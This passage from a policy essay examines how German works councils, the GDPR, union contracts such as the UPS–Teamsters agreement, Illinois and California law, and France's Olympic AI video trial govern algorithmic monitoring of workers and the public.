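In Germany, approval comes from works councils, which employees elect to represent them inside a company. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives a works council a say over the introduction and use of technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court reads "designed to" as "capable of", so an employer cannot avoid the rule by saying that it only wants to prevent accidents. (California's legislators dropped similar wording from AB 1883.)

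If the employer and the works council disagree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. An employer that goes ahead without the council's agreement or the board's decision risks an injunction. Since 2021, the law has treated an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess AI, and the employer pays for the expert. This helps when a product's functions are hard to learn from its brochure.

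The council can also bargain over new functions, because its rights cover use as well as introduction. But a council exists only where employees have elected one, and fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces have one, although most large ones do.

German courts are also more willing than the Garante to let employers use unlawfully collected evidence. In June 2023 the Federal Labour Court considered the dismissal of a foundry worker whom a gate camera had apparently recorded leaving before his shift. The court held that employers can normally rely on footage of deliberate misconduct from an openly visible camera, even if the recording broke data protection rules. It also held that a works agreement cannot prevent this, so a German works council has more influence over what a camera records than over whether a court can use the footage.

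### Making an impact assessment matter

Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an impact assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. Some employers skip the assessment. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes an Italian employer that located its remote workers and used the data to support disciplinary action without having done one.

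Liguori complains that companies often see the impact assessment as one more document to protect themselves. The GDPR makes this easy, because it does not require employers to publish the assessment and requires them to seek workers' views only "where appropriate". An employer must consult the data protection authority if a high risk remains after its safeguards, but the employer decides whether one does.

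The quickest thing to check in an assessment is its date, since one written after the employer signed the contract is unlikely to have changed anything. A good assessment also compares the product with less intrusive measures, using figures from the employer's own workplace, and records any objections from workers and how the employer answered them. It should name a result that would end the project, such as a false alarm rate above a set figure, and the employer should reopen the assessment whenever the vendor adds a function. An inspector could ask which settings changed because of the assessment. If none did, nobody may have used it, although an unusually well-designed system might have needed no changes.

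From December 2027, the AI Act will also require public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. A public bus operator might have to do this, but an ordinary haulier would not.

### The cost of waiting

Employers have a fair complaint about these requirements. Approval takes time, and a driver may fall asleep at the wheel before a conciliation board has set a date. The paperwork also costs a company with five lorries nearly as much as one with five hundred.

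The delay matters less if the employer can start with a device that keeps no records. A haulier could immediately fit in-cab alarms like those in the Australian freight study, then negotiate over whether the alarms should also alert a dispatcher. Lawmakers could encourage this by exempting closed-loop devices from approval, since they give employers no data for monitoring workers.

Some hazards require live data about people. If gas leaks at a chemical plant, the employer may need to know immediately where everyone is. A law could allow emergency use for, say, 30 days, as long as the employer notifies the union and the inspectorate on the first day and deletes the data if they later refuse approval. The permission should end automatically, because emergency systems tend to stay in place after the emergency, as Gaggle did in Minneapolis.

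Small companies could share much of the assessment work. An industry body could assess a popular camera once, and each haulier could then add its own routes, rosters and accident figures. The shared assessment would have to specify the settings as well as the product, since the same GPS unit can report every minute or every 15 minutes.

### What UPS and the Teamsters agreed

American law gives most workers no say over monitoring, so the parcel company UPS and its drivers' union, the Teamsters, settled the matter by contract. UPS had tested two devices from Lytx, according to FreightWaves' *UPS testing of telematics tools draws ire of union dissident group*. A sensor in the cab sounded an alert about the driver's habits, and a camera faced the road. The resulting agreement runs for five years from 1 August 2023, according to the University of Michigan, a UPS customer. Its main terms on monitoring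 are:

- UPS may not use driver-facing cameras or record audio or video in the cab.
- It may use driver-facing sensors, but only to sound an alert in the cab about distracted driving.
- Managers may use the sensors for coaching only while a driver is in training or in the first 30 days of qualification.
- UPS may not discipline anyone solely on the basis of technology.
- It must meet the union at least 45 days before a proposed change in technology.

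The Teamsters' *UPS National Master TA Highlights* (2023) adds that the union made UPS prove driver-facing cameras were disabled. Another Teamsters summary (2023) says UPS may not use outward-facing cameras for discipline, and that no sensor data will be recorded or given to management. That last promise is too broad given the coaching exception, since a manager cannot coach a new driver about an alert without learning of it.

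The main dispute is over whether the device should be called a "sensor". WSWS (2025), a socialist website hostile to the union's leadership, argues that it is really a camera because it collects images and analyses them with AI. That may well be right about the hardware, but it matters more to the driver whether the device sends data out of the cab. A camera that only triggers a beep is less intrusive than a GPS unit that sends a manager a list of stops.

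Some managers may have crossed that line. *Outward Cameras and In-Cab Sensors*, by the union reform group Teamsters for a Democratic Union, relays reports from some areas that managers were calling drivers into the office over sensor alerts. If the reports are accurate, data are reaching management after all. The group does not say how any grievance ended, and it gives no numbers to show how common the problem is.

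The group tells drivers to file grievances, so the person with the least information has to start the process. A driver can see a lens but not whether the sensor has sent an alert to the depot. The contract would be easier to enforce if it gave union stewards access to the system's settings and logs.

The Teamsters' 2022 agreement with DHL goes further in requiring that driver-facing cameras and audio recording be "disabled and rendered inoperable", as quoted by Teamsters for a Democratic Union. That is safer than a setting that someone can switch back on. Both promises also expire, and UPS drivers will have to win theirs again when their contract ends in the summer of 2028.

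### Checking a system while it runs

The company that ignored its Italian authorisation had accepted conditions that an inspector could have checked in an afternoon. An audit should compare the current settings with the approved ones, then check the access log, which records who opened which data and when. Trimac's "View All" tab, for example, would have been harmless if nobody had used it, and only a log could show whether anyone had.

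Workers can do some of this checking themselves. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a driver can ask for a copy of the data an employer holds about them, including clips and scores, and the employer normally has a month to reply. In a June 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether this right covers access logs. A man who was both an employee and a customer had learned that colleagues had looked at his customer records, and he wanted to know who had done so, when and why.

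The court held that he was entitled to the dates and the purposes. He could have the names only if he needed them to exercise his rights, and the court had to weigh his colleagues' rights too. A driver could therefore find out that someone opened a March clip in September, a week before a disciplinary meeting, but might not learn which manager opened it. An exemption should require the employer to keep a log, because the right is less useful without one.

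Regulators often start an investigation only after someone else has noticed a problem. The Garante Privacy opened one into Amazon's Italian warehouses after press reports, as the CNIL had done in France. France supervised its trial of AI video analysis for the 2024 Olympics more closely. The Sénat's *Vidéoprotection algorithmique, sécurité privée* (2025), a review by the upper house, reports six CNIL inspections during the Games and three others. They covered the interior ministry, the two software companies, and the rail and metro operators SNCF and RATP. The CNIL found that the operators had kept to the uses the law allowed, but its files were still open in February 2025.

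Under the AI Act, national authorities can demand a provider's technical documentation and, for a high-risk system, sometimes its source code. Anyone, including workers, can complain to these authorities. No authority appears to have announced a case under the emotion recognition ban yet. From December 2027, employers that use high-risk systems at work will have to keep the systems' automatic logs for at least six months. The logs record what the software did, so they may not show which manager read the results.

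### Private suits and official penalties

After a breach, someone needs both the right and the motive to act. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act gives that right to the people whose data a company took, while California's AB 1883 gives it mainly to officials.

Employers came to fear the Illinois Act because court rulings multiplied the damages they could face. BNSF, a railway company, required lorry drivers to scan their fingerprints at its yards. In October 2022 a jury found 45,600 reckless or intentional violations, which at $5,000 each came to $228 million. The judge later ordered a new trial on damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. In February 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that each scan was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that damages for about 9,500 employees could exceed $17 billion.

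The legislature's 2024 limit of one recovery per person was a reasonable response to such figures, but it also removed most of the difference in liability between a company that scanned its workers once and one that scanned them every day for years.

AB 1883 leaves the same question open. It sets a penalty of up to $500 "for each violation" but does not define a violation. Barnes & Thornburg warned employers that the total could rise quickly if officials count by employee, use or incident. The table compares the maximum penalty with damages for negligence under the Illinois Act. It assumes that an employer uses a banned tool on 200 workers for 250 shifts each, with one scan per shift.

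| | Counted once per worker | Counted once per worker per shift |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1883, up to $500 | $100,000 | $25 million |
| Illinois Act, $1,000 | $200,000 (the rule since 2024) | $50 million (the court's 2023 reading) |

A large company could treat a $100,000 penalty as part of the price of the tool, while $25 million would ruin many small ones. A drafter can avoid both results by stating what counts as one violation. If the law counts one violation per worker per fortnight, the same employer would face up to $2.6 million for a year.

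The Senate Appropriations Committee removed employees' right to sue from the bill, according to *AB 1883 (Bryan, D-Los Angeles)*, a bill tracker from the California Hospital Association, which opposed the bill. Under section 1582 of the enacted law, the $500 can still go to the employee as a statutory penalty or to the state as a civil penalty, but not both for the same violation.

The law does not specify how an employee would collect the money. The employee would probably file a claim with the Labor Commissioner. Only the commissioner and public prosecutors have express power to ask a court for an injunction, punitive damages and legal fees.

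California's Private Attorneys General Act may offer another route. It lets employees sue on the state's behalf for civil penalties under the Labor Code if officials do not act, and keep 35 per cent of the penalties. AB 1883 is in the Labor Code and does not exclude such suits. Employers will argue that the Senate meant to keep employees out of court, and no judge has considered the question yet.

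A law that only officials can enforce may go unenforced for years. Texas's biometric statute allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The law had been in force for more than a decade before the first suit, against Meta in 2022, which settled for $1.4 billion. Official enforcement can therefore be severe, but a haulier with forty lorries has little reason to expect it.

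Private suits also have drawbacks. Many American workers have signed agreements to take disputes to private arbitration, and current employees may be afraid to sue. In the Lytx case, fewer than one driver in twenty responded to the settlement. Suits also tend to concern missing forms, because those are easiest to prove. If employees could sue when officials had not acted within a few months, officials would have the first chance to deal with a complaint, and workers would not depend on the officials' budget.

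### France's Olympic trial and its end dates

France's trial of AI video analysis is a good test of sunset clauses because Parliament gave it an end date, an evaluation and strict limits from the start. A law of May 2023 let police and transport operators run software on camera images to protect sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm. The software was used to detect eight things, including abandoned objects, intruders, dense crowds and fires, and could not use facial recognition or other biometrics. A prefect, the state's local representative, had to authorise each use, for at most a month at a time. The trial was to end on 31 March 2025.

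The Conseil constitutionnel upheld the scheme, with reservations about its interpretation, in *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). Operators then used the software 47 times, on about 800 cameras, at a cost of roughly €0.9 million.

The results were poor for several uses. The Comité d'évaluation's official evaluation, *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d’images légalement collectées* (2025), reports that the SNCF received 270 alerts about abandoned objects during the Olympics. Of these, 168 were false, 81 correctly identified cleaning equipment, and 21 were of any use. At the Cannes film festival, the software raised 37,194 alarms. Staff checked 25,639 of them, and none required sending an officer.

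The software did better at detecting people in forbidden areas. Later tests in Cannes also went better, after staff moved the cameras and adjusted the thresholds. But according to the Senate's review, the whole trial led to only eight interventions on the ground. The committee called the software's usefulness "limited but real", partly because it drew operators' attention to risky situations. It also noted that heavy policing at the Games had made the software less necessary. The committee found no breach of civil liberties, but warned that people might get used to the technology.

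It also left politicians to decide whether to end or extend the trial. The Senate's review concluded that the results were too limited to justify either abandoning the system or making it permanent, and recommended an extension. Weak results became a reason for more time, much as a low number of positive drug tests had counted in favour of testing customs officers. The Senate did have an argument for the extension, since most events lasted two or three days and operators needed longer to adjust the software.

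In April 2025, the constitutional court struck out the first attempt to extend the trial because it had no connection with the transport bill that contained it (La Quadrature du Net, 2025). Parliament then extended the trial to the end of 2027 in a law for the 2030 Winter Olympics. In the committee debate, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, one speaker said that an experiment was not meant to go on for ever and pointed out that the proposed extension would end before those Games.

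A wide-ranging 2026 security law called RIPOST extended the trial a second time. In June, K/Bidi and Faucillon (2026), in *Amendement n°CL513*, asked a committee of the Assembly to delete the extension, and the committee did so. The government had it restored, arguing in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale that the purposes stayed strictly the same. The trial now runs until the end of 2030. The constitutional court upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026).

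The purposes may be the same, but the software can now be used in more places. La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains that it can watch the surroundings of buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even when no event is taking place. Permits can last three months instead of one, and prefects can renew them while the threat lasts. The group, which campaigns against the technology, expects nearly permanent use. The government's amendment required suspension once the conditions for a permit no longer hold, but a permanent risk of terrorism would satisfy them indefinitely.

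The end dates produced public figures that few employers would volunteer, and forced the government to win a vote each time it wanted to renew the power. They did not end the trial, because the law never stated what result would count as failure. A better clause would have set a standard in advance for each use and dropped any use that missed it. Fire detection would have been an obvious use to drop, since the committee found it very unsatisfactory because the software mistook headlights and illuminated signs for flames. The clause could also have required separate votes on renewing the power and widening it.

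The evaluators' independence also matters. The committee's independent members sat with representatives of the services that used the software, including the Paris police prefect, Laurent Nuñez. By 2026 he was the interior minister behind the RIPOST law. La Quadrature du Net writes that it is unclear whether the committee will continue. If it does not, Parliament will have less evidence in 2030 than it had in 2025.
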